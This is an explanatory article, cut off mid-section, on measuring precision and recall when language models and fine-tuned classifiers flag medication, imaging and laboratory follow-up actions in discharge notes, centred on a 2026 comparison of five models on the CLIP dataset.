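# Precision and recall in language-model screening for medication, imaging and laboratory follow-up

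## What is a follow-up action, and what do precision and recall measure?

A follow-up action is something a clinician or patient must still do after a hospital stay, a clinic visit or a test, such as stopping a drug, repeating a scan or checking a blood result. Clinicians write most of these actions in free text, and hospitals have begun to use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read that text and flag the actions in it. Such a system can miss a real action, or it can flag a passage that requires no action (a false flag). Recall is the share of real actions that the system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Changing the settings to improve one usually worsens the other.

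### From the hospital to the family doctor

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor there writes a discharge summary, or discharge note. US hospital rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) require it to include "provisions for follow-up care" and give the hospital 30 days to complete the record. In England, contract guidance from NHS England (2018) gives hospitals 24 hours to send the summary to the patient's general practitioner (GP), the family doctor who takes over.

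The hospital's record system may fill in much of the discharge summary. The UK standard for these summaries, PRSB's *Transfer of Care*, has 22 sections. Under this standard, the record system should fill in diagnoses, procedures, medications and test results, and the doctor adds the clinical summary, the plan and the requested actions. The part the next doctor most needs is therefore a few typed lines among pages of automatically generated text.

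The next doctor often has little information beyond the discharge summary. Chatterton, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*, cite studies in which hospital and outpatient physicians spoke or wrote to each other directly only 23–38% of the time. The 20 Californian physicians they interviewed complained of "note bloat", such as day-by-day changes in a patient's oxygen or copied orders that made sense only on the ward. Most wanted a short to-do list at the top. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires six things in a summary but doesn't require a task list for the next doctor.

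Spencer, Shariff and colleagues (2025), in *Safety issues in post-discharge care of older patients in general practice*, estimate that an average English practice of 10,000 patients receives about four discharge summaries each working day for people aged 65 or over. In the ten practices they observed, GPs, pharmacists or administrators processed the summaries, and as many as four people handled a single summary.

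*General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults* (Klepacz, Long and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 263 older patients at seven English practices. Hospital doctors had requested at least one action in 160 of the discharge summaries. They requested 551 actions, including 384 medication changes and 58 tests or investigations. The practices left 50 undone with no explanation in the record, and patients were harmed in a few of these cases. Not all 50 were oversights, because some requests were unclear or inappropriate, and in other cases a clinician may have had a good reason but not written it down. A system that flags actions could help when nobody has noticed a request, but it can't do much if the request is impossible to understand.

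Radiology reports go from the radiologist to the clinician who ordered the scan, who may not read the whole report. McCoubrie (2026) writes in *The rules of actionable reporting* that the conclusion is the only section busy clinicians are sure to read, particularly if the report is long. In a French survey of 1,253 physicians, 17.4% said they read only the conclusion of CT and MRI reports (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*). Only 7.4% of the physicians contacted replied, and most of those were under 35, so the true share could be quite different. These readers will miss a recommendation that appears only in the body of the report.

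Whether a radiology report recommends follow-up depends partly on who wrote it. *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* cites a large analysis in which radiologists differed nearly sevenfold in how likely they were to recommend follow-up imaging, after adjustment for differences between patients and exams. The output of a system that extracts written recommendations will therefore also vary by radiologist.

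### What counts as an action

Most work on discharge notes relies on the definition in *CLIP* (Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2021), a public set of 718 hospital discharge notes in which clinicians marked follow-up actions in seven categories. *CLIP* defines an action item as a statement that "explicitly or implicitly directs the reader to an action" that should follow from the hospital stay. The medication category covers drugs that someone must stop, hold, restart or adjust, and drugs with an end date. The imaging and laboratory categories cover tests that someone still has to order and tests whose results are pending. The example sentences below are invented.

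| Category | A follow-up action | A near-miss that is not one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medication | "Take cephalexin until 14 March, then stop." | "Continue metoprolol at the usual dose." |
| Imaging | "Repeat chest CT in three months to see whether the nodule has grown." | "Chest X-ray on admission showed clear lungs." |
| Laboratory | "Potassium was low at discharge; please recheck within a week." | "Low potassium on day 2, since corrected." |

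The near-misses share most of their vocabulary with the real actions, so searching for drug names or the word "CT" is a poor way to tell them apart. In *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026) instruct their models to treat a drug the patient keeps taking as non-actionable, because nothing changes, and to treat "follow up as needed" the same way, because it gives nobody a task.

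Other near-misses come from the patient's history. In *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) generated artificial clinic notes to test their software and included past procedures, family history and the duration of symptoms as distractors. For example, a cough "for three months" is worded much like a scan "in three months". The notes also included shorthand that clinicians use, such as "RTC 3mo" for a return to clinic in three months.

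What counts as a follow-up action is partly a convention, though, and depends on whose work is being considered. The CLIP annotators did not label simple additions to the medication list, such as a patient discharged on bedtime insulin, because these typically need nothing further from the doctor. But in the English records that Klepacz and colleagues reviewed, 266 of the 384 medication requests were to start a new repeat prescription, as were 24 of the 30 medication requests that were not carried out. An English practice has to set up the repeat prescription, a task the American annotators would often not have counted as follow-up. A system could therefore have perfect recall against the CLIP labels and still miss many of the most common medication requests in England.

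### How a system reads a note

To prompt a language model for this task, a developer writes an instruction in plain English, and the model writes out a list of action items. For example, *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text tasks, includes an instruction to identify the action items in a discharge summary. A fine-tuned classifier is usually a smaller model, such as BERT, that developers have trained on sentences labelled by clinicians. It gives each new sentence a score for each category.

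### Counting errors in 1,000 sentences

The table uses invented counts for a system that reads 1,000 sentences, 100 of which contain a real follow-up action. That is about six discharge notes, since the CLIP notes average roughly 160 sentences each. The 10% share is close to the 11% that Mullenbach and colleagues found across all seven of their categories.

| | Real action | No action | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
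| Flagged | 80 true flags | 40 false flags | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 misses | 860 correctly unflagged | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | Share of sentences with a real action | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of real actions that the system flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
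| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of flags that are correct | 80 / 120 = 67% |
| Specificity | Share of non-actions that the system leaves unflagged | 860 / 900 = 96% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | Share of all sentences that the system gets right | 940 / 1,000 = 94% |

Recall and precision have the same numerator, the 80 true flags, so they are easy to mix up. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by what is already known. Recall starts with the sentences known to contain an action and measures the share that the system flagged. Precision starts with the flagged sentences and measures the share that contain an action, which is two in three in this example. A doctor looking at a flag is in this second position, knowing that the sentence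 was flagged but not whether the flag is right.

Recall is also harder to estimate than precision. Staff can estimate precision by checking the flagged sentences, but to estimate recall, someone has to read at least a sample of the 880 sentences the system did not flag, which is the reading it was supposed to save.

Accuracy is close to useless for rare events. A system that never flags anything gets all 900 non-actions right and scores 90%, only four points below the system in the table, even though it misses every action. The problem is worse for single categories. In the CLIP training notes, only 0.18% of sentences contain an imaging action, so a system that never flags imaging would be about 99.8% accurate.

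F1 is the usual replacement. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. In terms of the table, F1 equals 2 × true flags / (2 × true flags + false flags + misses). Its weakness is that it counts a false flag and a miss equally. A second system that finds only 67 of the 100 actions but raises only 17 false flags also has an F1 of 0.73, although it misses 13 more actions, and a hospital would have reason to prefer one system to the other. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 performance measures against two criteria, and F1 was the only one to fail both. Roughly, the criteria were whether the correct probabilities get the best expected score, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the consequences of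 errors.

Prevalence matters because precision depends on it, even if the system itself doesn't change:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With recall at 80%, specificity at the table's 96%, and the CLIP frequencies for single categories, precision drops from 67% to about 26% for medication actions (about 19 per 1,000 sentences), 11% for laboratory actions (about 7 per 1,000), and under 4% for imaging (about 2 per 1,000). For imaging, that means some 44 false flags for one or two true ones. Real systems should have higher specificity, and so do better, on imaging because so few sentences in a note mention a future scan. Still, a specificity that sounds excellent may be far too low for a rare category.

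Prevalence also depends on the unit counted. About 11% of the sentences in the CLIP notes contain a follow-up action, but 61% of the English discharge summaries contained at least one request. Precision per sentence therefore differs from precision per patient, and two systems' figures are comparable only if both used the same unit.

### Moving the threshold and changing the system

Many systems estimate the probability that a sentence contains an action and flag the sentence if that probability is above a threshold. The system in the 1,000-sentence example, here called System A, has a threshold of 0.3. The table shows how it might perform at two other thresholds and adds a better system, System B. All the numbers are again invented.

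| System and threshold | True flags | False flags | Misses | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A at 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 86% | 60% |
| A at 0.3 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 80% |
| A at 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% | 90% |
| B at 0.3 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 90% |

Each pair of precision and recall values is an operating point. *Precision-Recall*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains why lowering the threshold can never reduce recall. The number of real actions is fixed, and every sentence above the old threshold is still above the new one, so the number of true flags can only stay the same or grow.

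Lowering the threshold can raise or lower precision. Precision falls if the newly flagged sentences contain a smaller share of real actions than the existing flags, as they normally do because the system scored them lower. But if the old threshold was very strict, the next few sentences may all contain real actions, which would raise precision. When a test set has only a handful of imaging actions, a single sentence can change precision a lot.

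The overall precision at a threshold doesn't show how many of the flags added by the last reduction are false. When System A's threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3, it gains 20 true flags and 30 false ones, or 1.5 false flags for each additional follow-up action found. From 0.3 to 0.1, it gains 10 true flags and 50 false ones, or five false flags for each additional action. Someone deciding whether to lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 should use this five-to-one ratio rather than the overall precision of 50%.

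A precision-recall curve plots a system's precision against its recall at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve. Replacing the system gives a new curve, and a better system's curve lies closer to the upper right corner, where both precision and recall are high. System B at a threshold of 0.3 finds as many actions as System A at 0.1, with a third of the false flags. The trade-off between precision and recall holds within one system, so high recall does not always require giving up precision.

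Real systems can also differ in both precision and recall. Dalmia and colleagues tested five language models on whether a sentence in a discharge note was actionable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 84% precision and 79% recall, while MedGemma-27B, a model that Google specialised for medicine, reached 38% precision and 58% recall. No ordinary adjustment of MedGemma's threshold would close both gaps. Rewriting a prompt can also amount to creating a new system. In the design Dalmia and colleagues chose to reduce false flags, the model first classifies a sentence as actionable or not, and only then assigns a category.

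Models with closer scores are harder to compare. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had 80% precision and 80% recall on the same test, slightly lower precision than GPT-5.2 and slightly higher recall. The two models may be about equally good but operating at different points on similar precision-recall curves, or one may be better at most settings. A single operating point for each model isn't enough to tell which is true, because that would require precision figures for both models at the same recall.

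## What did the 2026 discharge-note study find for each category?

In May 2026 Dalmia and colleagues, three researchers at the AI company Centific, published precision and recall for five language models in each of CLIP's seven categories. For medication, Claude Sonnet 3.5 has both the highest recall and the highest precision of the five, so the scores do not support the researchers' view that it finds more actions by accepting more false flags. For laboratory tests, the scores do support their view that Gemini 3 Flash finds fewer actions but keeps false flags low. Gemini is the better choice there only if a miss is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a false flag. For imaging, the model with the highest recall raises about 35 extra false flags for each extra action it finds, which is a poor trade-off by almost any standard.

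### The CLIP notes and their labels

Mullenbach and colleagues drew the 718 CLIP notes at random from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The sample includes only patients who survived and returned to their own doctors' care. Four physicians and one resident (a doctor still in specialist training) spent three months marking the passages that call for action. Software then converted the marked passages into labels for whole sentences.

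To check consistency, two of the physicians independently marked the same 13 notes, about 2,600 sentences in total. They agreed closely on whether a sentence should have any label, with an F1 of 0.93. The check didn't cover categories, so it doesn't show how often two physicians would agree that a sentence is, for example, a medication action rather than a patient instruction.

The largest category is patient instructions. The annotators couldn't agree on which instructions were specific enough to the patient to count, so Mullenbach and colleagues had software label every sentence under the headings "Followup instructions" and "Discharge instructions" as a patient instruction. The annotators added others by hand.

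The table gives each category's share of the training sentences. The last column applies these shares to the 100 test notes, so its numbers are estimates.

| Category | Share of sentences | Expected in 100 test notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient instructions | 6.55% | 1,021 |
| Appointments | 4.59% | 716 |
| Medication | 1.88% | 293 |
| Laboratory | 0.69% | 108 |
| Procedures | 0.28% | 44 |
| Imaging | 0.18% | 28 |
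| Other | 0.05% | 8 |

The shares add up to more than the 11% of sentences with a label because 28.6% of labelled sentences have more than one. The test notes contain 15,591 sentences, and 1,771 of them have at least one label. Of the other notes, 518 are for training and 100 are for validation (choosing settings such as thresholds).

### Two prompts, five models and two older classifiers

Dalmia and colleagues split each note into batches of 15 consecutive sentences and gave each model two prompts, the first to pick out the actionable sentences and the second to categorise them. The second prompt gave definitions, examples and counterexamples, and allowed more than one category per sentence. They wrote four versions of the prompts, studying the errors after each one, and also compared batches of 10, 15 and 30 sentences on the training notes.

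*BRIDGE* gives some support for putting examples in the prompt. Across its 87 clinical tasks, five worked examples raised the average score of 91 of the 95 models.

The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, MedGemma-27B, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. None was trained on the CLIP labels for this study. *Model deprecations*, published by Anthropic, lists Claude Sonnet 3.5 as retired from Anthropic's own platforms in October 2025, about seven months before the study came out, and includes Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the company's active models. Because newer models have since appeared, the scores are a poor guide to the performance a hospital could get today. They are still useful for working out how much a difference in precision or recall matters.

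For comparison, Dalmia and colleagues used the published scores of two fine-tuned BERT classifiers from Mullenbach and colleagues. Both classifiers read each sentence together with the two before it and the two after, and both had additional training on unlabelled hospital text before they were trained on the 518 labelled notes. For that additional training, one used all the MIMIC-III discharge notes, and the other used only 250,000 sentences that an earlier classifier had scored as likely to contain an action.

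ASAPP Research's *asappresearch/clip*, the public code for the dataset, supplies these classifiers with a separate threshold for each category, so a hospital could lower the medication threshold, trading precision for recall, without changing the imaging one. Mullenbach and colleagues set each threshold to give the highest F1 on the validation notes. F1 gives misses no extra weight, although they describe misses as the most serious type of error in this use. Dalmia and colleagues report only one operating point per category for each language model.

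Dalmia and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had systematically compared modern language models with fine-tuned classifiers on this task. The word "modern" matters because *BRIDGE* had already included CLIP among its tasks, and *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) had compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned classifiers on a quarter of the CLIP test set. GPT-3's macro F1, the plain average of the seven categories' F1 scores, was 0.146, against 0.707 for BioClinRoBERTa, a fine-tuned model about 500 times smaller. Even classifiers trained on only five discharge notes scored higher than GPT-3.

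GPT-5.2 had the highest macro F1 of the five language models in the 2026 study, at 0.570. It scored much higher than GPT-3 but below the better BERT classifier, which reached 0.668, and further below BioClinRoBERTa, which Dalmia and colleagues did not include.

### From percentages to counts

The table gives precision first and recall second.

| Model | Medication | Laboratory | Imaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
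| GPT-5.2 | 42% / 39% | 73% / 74% | 54% / 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% / 42% | 89% / 66% | 49% / 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 48% / 67% | 70% / 70% | 51% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% / 32% | 60% / 60% | 56% / 52% |
| MedGemma-27B | 38% / 33% | 52% / 53% | 20% / 57% |

Counts are easier to compare than percentages. For every 100 real actions, recall gives the number found, and the number of false flags follows from precision:

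false flags = actions found × (1 − precision) / precision

For Claude on medication, this is 67 × 0.52 / 0.48, or about 72 false flags. The next table repeats the calculation for every model, using the unrounded scores. Each cell shows the number of actions found, then the number of false flags.

| Model | Medication | Laboratory | Imaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 39 found, 54 false | 74 found, 27 false | 51 found, 43 false |
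| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 found, 56 false | 66 found, 9 false | 48 found, 50 false |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 67 found, 72 false | 70 found, 31 false | 48 found, 46 false |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32 found, 70 false | 60 found, 40 false | 52 found, 41 false |
| MedGemma-27B | 33 found, 54 false | 53 found, 49 false | 57 found, 222 false |

An "action" in these counts is a labelled sentence, so a single request spread over two sentences counts twice.

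### Medication

On this test, Claude was better than GPT-5.2 at telling medication actions from other sentences. It had both higher recall and higher precision (48% against 42%), so a hospital choosing between the two would not have to give up precision to get recall. Dalmia and colleagues attribute Claude's medication recall to "a bias toward capturing more true cases", with more false positives as a result. But if Claude were only readier than GPT-5.2 to call something a medication action, its precision would normally be lower.

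Claude raises more false flags than GPT-5.2, 72 against 54, because it raises more flags altogether. It finds 28 more actions with those 18 or 19 extra false flags, or about two-thirds of a false flag per extra action. GPT-5.2 would be the better choice only for someone who considers a false flag at least one and a half times as bad as a miss. Claude has a larger advantage over DeepSeek, finding 35 more actions with about two more false flags.

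Claude's result is still not good. It misses a third of the medication actions, and more than half of its medication flags are wrong. Over the 100 test notes, it makes roughly 97 misses and 212 false flags, or about one miss and two false flags per note.

The better BERT classifier probably did much better on medication. Its F1 was 0.668. Mullenbach and colleagues did not publish its precision and recall, but neither can be lower than F1 / (2 − F1), the value it would have if the other were 100%. Both were therefore at least about 50%, higher than GPT-5.2's. If BERT's recall was the same as Claude's, its precision was about 67%, which means 33 false flags per 100 real actions instead of 72.

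Medication is difficult partly because CLIP's rules count an antibiotic with an end date but not the routine daily drug listed next to it. BERT had 518 notes to learn this convention from, while the language models had only a definition and some examples. Mullenbach and colleagues' description of BERT's misses suggests that timing is also a difficulty. Many of the training sentences gave an explicit duration, such as "for 14 days", but many of the actions BERT missed depended on another event, such as returning to a usual dose after finishing a course of prednisone (a steroid), or trying a drug only if the patient needs further treatment.

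### Laboratory tests

For laboratory actions, the choice is between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. GPT-5.2 finds more actions than Claude, DeepSeek or MedGemma and raises fewer false flags than any of them. Gemini finds fewer actions than GPT-5.2 but raises far fewer false flags.

Dalmia and colleagues favour Gemini's profile because, they say, its high precision "minimizes spurious orders" and reduces unnecessary work. The study counted labels on sentences, and no clinician acted on them, so it can't show how many false flags would have led to a blood test. Per 100 real laboratory actions, GPT-5.2 found about 8 more than Gemini but also raised about 19 more false flags, or 2.4 for each extra action found.

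Which model is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. Gemini had 34 misses and 9 false flags, while GPT-5.2 had 26 misses and 27 false flags. If the two errors are equally bad, Gemini is better, with a total of 43 against 53. If a miss is five times as bad, GPT-5.2 is better, with a weighted total of 157 (26 × 5 + 27) against 179 (34 × 5 + 9). The two models tie when a miss is about 2.4 times as bad as a false flag. F1 weights the errors equally and ranks Gemini first, at 0.754 against 0.733.

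Over 100 discharge notes, GPT-5.2 would find about 8 more laboratory actions than Gemini and raise about 20 more false flags, or one for every five notes. Few doctors would notice the extra reading, so the argument for Gemini depends mostly on how often a false flag leads to an unnecessary blood test.

The figure of 2.4 applies to replacing Gemini with GPT-5.2, not to raising Gemini's own recall. A looser prompt might have let Gemini find the same 8 actions with fewer false flags than GPT-5.2.

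### Imaging

MedGemma has the highest imaging recall of the five models, so a hospital choosing by recall alone would pick it. For every 100 imaging actions, MedGemma finds 57 and raises 222 false flags, while DeepSeek finds 52 and raises 41. MedGemma therefore raises about 180 more false flags to find 5 more actions.

Imaging actions are rare, and the 100 test notes should contain only about 28 of them. MedGemma's advantage therefore amounts to one or two sentences, which is too few to show that its recall is better. It also raises about 50 more false flags.

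MedGemma wrongly flags only about 0.4% of the sentences that contain no imaging action, but four out of five of its imaging flags are false. Dalmia and colleagues think the model has trouble telling clinically informative statements from instructions, perhaps because its training concentrated on answering medical questions. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits discharge notes, which describe many scans that have already happened.

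MedGemma finds only a third of the medication actions, fewer than any other model except DeepSeek, so a hospital couldn't assume from its imaging score that it would have high recall in other categories.

The other four models perform similarly on imaging, with DeepSeek slightly ahead on both measures. All four miss about half of the imaging actions. The BERT classifiers' F1 of about 0.57 is only a little higher than DeepSeek's 0.54. There were far fewer examples for fine-tuning on imaging than on medication, just 0.18% of sentences.

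### What the first stage filters out

Every action has to pass the first prompt before the second can categorise it. If the first stage wrongly judges a sentence "not actionable", the second never receives it, and no improvement to the second prompt can bring it back. The recall of the whole system for a category is therefore a product:

overall recall = share of real actions that pass stage one × share of those that stage two categorises correctly

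If 80% of medication actions pass the first stage and the second stage categorises 90% of those correctly, overall recall is 72%. Even a perfect second stage would raise overall recall only to 80%. The table shows the five models' first-stage results, with counts calculated from their precision and recall.

| Model | Stage-one recall | Real actions lost (of 1,771) | Non-actions passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
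| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.8% | 358 | 347 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 381 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73.9% | 462 | 482 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.5% | 593 | 612 |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.2% | 740 | 1,689 |

Even the best model misses a fifth of the labelled sentences at this stage. Gemini keeps 23 more real actions than GPT-5.2 but also about 90 more non-actions, or 3.9 for each extra real action. Dalmia and colleagues conclude that the language models match or beat the BERT classifiers at this stage, but the main scores they compare are different measures.

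Stage-one recall is a poor measure of performance on any one category, because most labels are patient instructions and appointments. About one labelled sentence in six concerns medication and about one in sixty concerns imaging, so a model could discard every imaging action and lose less than two percentage points of stage-one recall.

The models probably perform worse than average on medication actions at this stage, for two reasons that Dalmia and colleagues identify. Some of these actions are only implied. A note may record that the hospital started warfarin, a blood thinner, and give a target range for the INR, the blood test that measures its effect. A doctor knows that someone must keep checking the INR, but the models often discard the sentence because it is in the past tense and contains no instruction.

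The other reason is that notes are split into batches of 15 sentences. A split can separate the heading "Discharge Medications" from the drugs listed under it, leaving the model with a list of drugs and no indication of what the list is for. A typical note has about 156 sentences, and so ten splits. Overlapping batches would probably help. BERT has no fixed splits because its window moves with each sentence, but the window extends only two sentences each way, so it can still miss the heading of a long list.

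A medication action can also pass the first stage and then receive the wrong category. If each model discarded the same share of medication actions as of all actions at stage one, GPT-5.2's 61 misses per 100 medication actions would include about 21 sentences discarded at that stage and about 40 classified as actionable but not labelled as medication. The same calculation for Claude gives 26 discarded and 7 miscategorised. Stage one probably discards a larger share of medication actions than of actions overall, so the true numbers of miscategorised actions are likely to be lower, but the difference between the two models is large.

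How much a wrong category matters depends on what the hospital does with the flags. If a doctor receives the whole note with all the actionable sentences highlighted, a medication change mislabelled "patient instruction" is still visible. Mullenbach and colleagues had this use in mind when they called showing the sentences the primary objective and categorising them a secondary benefit. If the system sends medication flags to a pharmacist and imaging flags to someone else, a miscategorised action may not reach anyone who can act on it. GPT-5.2 might therefore highlight medication changes reasonably well but do poorly at sending them to the right person.

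These calculations assume that the published recall for each category counts the actions lost at stage one as misses. This is the natural reading, because sentences that fail the first stage get no category label, but Dalmia and colleagues do not state it. If their figures cover only the sentences that reached the second stage, overall recall is lower than the figures in the tables. With equal losses across categories, Claude's medication recall would fall from 67% to 49% and GPT-5.2's from 39% to 31%. The break-even ratio for laboratory tests would rise from 2.4 to about 2.8. MedGemma's imaging recall would fall to 33%, slightly below DeepSeek's 34%, so its extra false flags would bring no gain in recall over DeepSeek.

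Later work suggests that identifying an action's type is fairly easy once someone has found the action. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) combined CLIP with four other collections and gave five language models the exact passage that contains each action. The models chose the right type from a list of ten 85–91% of the time, but only 18–35% of their answers were also right about what to do, how binding the request was and how strongly the note worded it.

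That result doesn't fit well with Dalmia and colleagues' view that language models fall behind at categorising. The most likely explanation is that the two tests define a medication action differently. *Clinical Intent Extraction* counts any sentence about a drug that someone should take, whereas in CLIP the label depends on whether the drug has an end date or needs adjusting. A model can therefore recognise that a sentence is about medication and still get the CLIP label wrong.

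Dalmia and colleagues suggest choosing a different model or threshold for each category. They also suggest having a language model do the filtering and a fine-tuned classifier assign the categories, but this design would still be limited by the first stage. The first prompt uses a single question to cover all seven categories, so loosening it to catch more implied medication changes could also let through more descriptions of old scans. A hospital that wants high recall for medication and high precision for imaging would need a first stage that treats the two differently, or no shared first stage.

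## How far can those scores be trusted?

Claude Sonnet 3.5's lead in medication recall is too large to be due to chance, and so is Gemini 3 Flash's lead over GPT-5.2 in laboratory precision. The 100 test notes contain too few imaging actions to rank the five models by imaging recall. The claim that language models beat BERT at finding actionable sentences is wrong because it compares two different measures. Dalmia and colleagues also argue that faulty labels make the language models look worse than they are. This is plausible, especially for medication, but they support it with examples rather than counts.

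### Faulty labels and unstated actions

Dalmia and colleagues discuss sentences such as "STOPPED: Lasix, please stop taking this medication", which the models labeled as both a medication action and a patient instruction. Both labels are correct under CLIP's own definitions. But when such a sentence comes under the heading "Discharge Instructions", it often has only the patient-instruction label in CLIP, so the models' medication label counts as a false positive.

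Dalmia and colleagues blame the software rule that labels everything under that heading as a patient instruction. But Mullenbach and colleagues describe the rule as adding a label without removing any, and many CLIP sentences have several. An annotator may have overlooked the medication label. If so, the only way to learn how common the problem is would be to check the sentences.

Their other main example is less convincing. The annotators marked two antibiotics, levofloxacin and Flagyl, in one note's list of discharge drugs, but not aspirin, enalapril, oxycodone or three other drugs. This follows the CLIP rule that a drug counts if it has an end date. The odd medication label is on a sentence earlier in the note, which gives no instruction and only records that the hospital stopped ampicillin and continued the two antibiotics. A model that flags both antibiotics in the list but not this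 sentence loses recall, although a doctor reading its flags would miss nothing.

Headings cause a similar problem. *CLIP*'s software often treats a heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" as a separate sentence, and *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* notes that the heading then takes the label of the sentence after it, although doctors don't need headings flagged. BERT could learn this pattern in training, but a model working from a prompt would have little basis for inferring it. When Apartsin and Aperstein had three language models re-extract the actions in CLIP notes, with the original labels as hints, the result matched only 42% of those labels. The unmatched labels were mostly on headings and appointment logistics.

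The warfarin sentence reads "Warfarin anticoagulation was initiated with a goal INR between 1.5–2.5". The right dose varies between patients and over time, so someone has to keep measuring the INR and may have to change the dose. The sentence therefore implies a laboratory action and arguably a medication action too, since CLIP counts new drugs that may need dose adjustment. The score depends on which labels the annotators chose.

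| Model's output | If the label is laboratory only | If the labels are laboratory and medication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No flag | 1 laboratory miss | 1 laboratory miss, 1 medication miss |
| Medication | 1 laboratory miss, 1 medication false flag | 1 laboratory miss |
| Laboratory | No error | 1 medication miss |
| Both | 1 medication false flag | No error |

The label here is correct. The models often discard the sentence at the first stage, which is an error in either column. The miss would be harmless only if the model flagged another sentence in the note with a request for the INR check.

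The physicians' agreement on 13 notes, measured without distinguishing categories, gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At the usual frequencies, those notes would contain about 49 medication sentences, 18 laboratory sentences and 5 imaging sentences, so a separate kappa for imaging would have been unreliable.

Apartsin and Aperstein did measure agreement on the type of action, and their two annotators reached a kappa of 0.76. The annotators agreed 96% of the time on whether a passage described a future action at all. The main annotator was a computer-science student, and the sample deliberately included many unusual cases, so physicians might agree more often on CLIP's categories.

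Missing labels could change the medication scores a lot. For every 100 labelled medication actions, Claude found 67 and raised 72 false flags. If half of those false flags were real actions without a label, Claude would have found 103 of 136 actions. Its precision would rise from 48% to 74% and its recall from 67% to 76%. This assumes Claude missed no unlabelled actions.

### How much could be chance

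Neither Mullenbach and colleagues nor Dalmia and colleagues published the number of test sentences in each category. The estimates from the training notes are 293 for medication, 108 for laboratory tests and 28 for imaging. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's recall, calculated from these estimates by Wilson's method. The interval is roughly the range of true values compatible with the result.

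| Model | Medication recall | Laboratory recall | Imaging recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 34–45% | 65–81% | 34–68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37–48% | 57–74% | 31–66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 61–72% | 61–78% | 31–66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27–37% | 51–69% | 34–69% |
| MedGemma-27B | 27–38% | 44–62% | 39–73% |

Claude's medication recall is well above every other model's. It leads GPT-5.2 by 28 percentage points in recall (interval about 20 to 36) but by only 6 points in precision (interval −2 to 14), so it may be no more precise. Even with equal precision, its higher recall would make Claude the better model.

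For laboratory tests, Gemini's precision is about 15 points higher than GPT-5.2's, with an interval of roughly 5 to 26, so this difference is probably real. GPT-5.2's 8-point lead in recall is much less certain, with an interval from −4 to 20. This makes the break-even ratio of 2.4 very uncertain. If the extra false flags stayed the same, the ratio would be about 1 with a true recall lead of 20 points and over 9 with a lead of 2 points.

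Both models were tested on the same notes, so a list of the sentences each one found would be more informative than these totals. If GPT-5.2 found everything Gemini found and eight more, a gap that one-sided would arise by chance about one time in 130. If instead GPT-5.2 found 15 sentences that Gemini missed and missed 7 that Gemini found, the same gap of eight would arise by chance about one time in seven.

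For imaging, the five recall intervals overlap almost completely. The one clear difference is MedGemma's low precision, 13–31% against 37–73% for DeepSeek. Measuring imaging recall to within 5 points would take about 380 imaging sentences, or nearly 1,400 notes, almost twice as many as CLIP contains.

The published imaging scores also suggest that the models were not all tested on the same sentences. DeepSeek's precision, recall and F1 fit 15 actions found out of 29, with 12 false flags. MedGemma's scores fit 21 found out of 37, with 82 false flags. A shared test set would need at least 118 imaging actions to produce both recall figures, about four times the expected number. Sentences may have dropped out of the count when a model's output was in the wrong format, but Dalmia and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

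The true intervals are probably wider than those in the table, which were calculated as if every sentence were independent. Sentences in the same note are related, and a model that fails to recognise a medication list may miss every drug in it. Laufer and colleagues accounted for this in their study by resampling whole notes 1,000 times and recalculating the scores each time.

Dalmia and colleagues ran each model once. They argue that repeated runs would give identical results because they set the models' temperature (the randomness in their choice of words) to zero. Even if that is true, the scores could be different on another 100 notes.

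### Two measures called macro F1

Dalmia and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 beat BERT at the first stage, with a macro F1 of 0.895 against 0.668, but the two numbers average different sets of F1 scores.

GPT-5.2's macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, 0.813 for finding actionable sentences and about 0.977 for recognising non-actionable ones. A high second score is easy to get because 89% of sentences are non-actionable. A system that flagged nothing would score 0 on the first and 0.94 on the second, for a macro F1 of 0.47.

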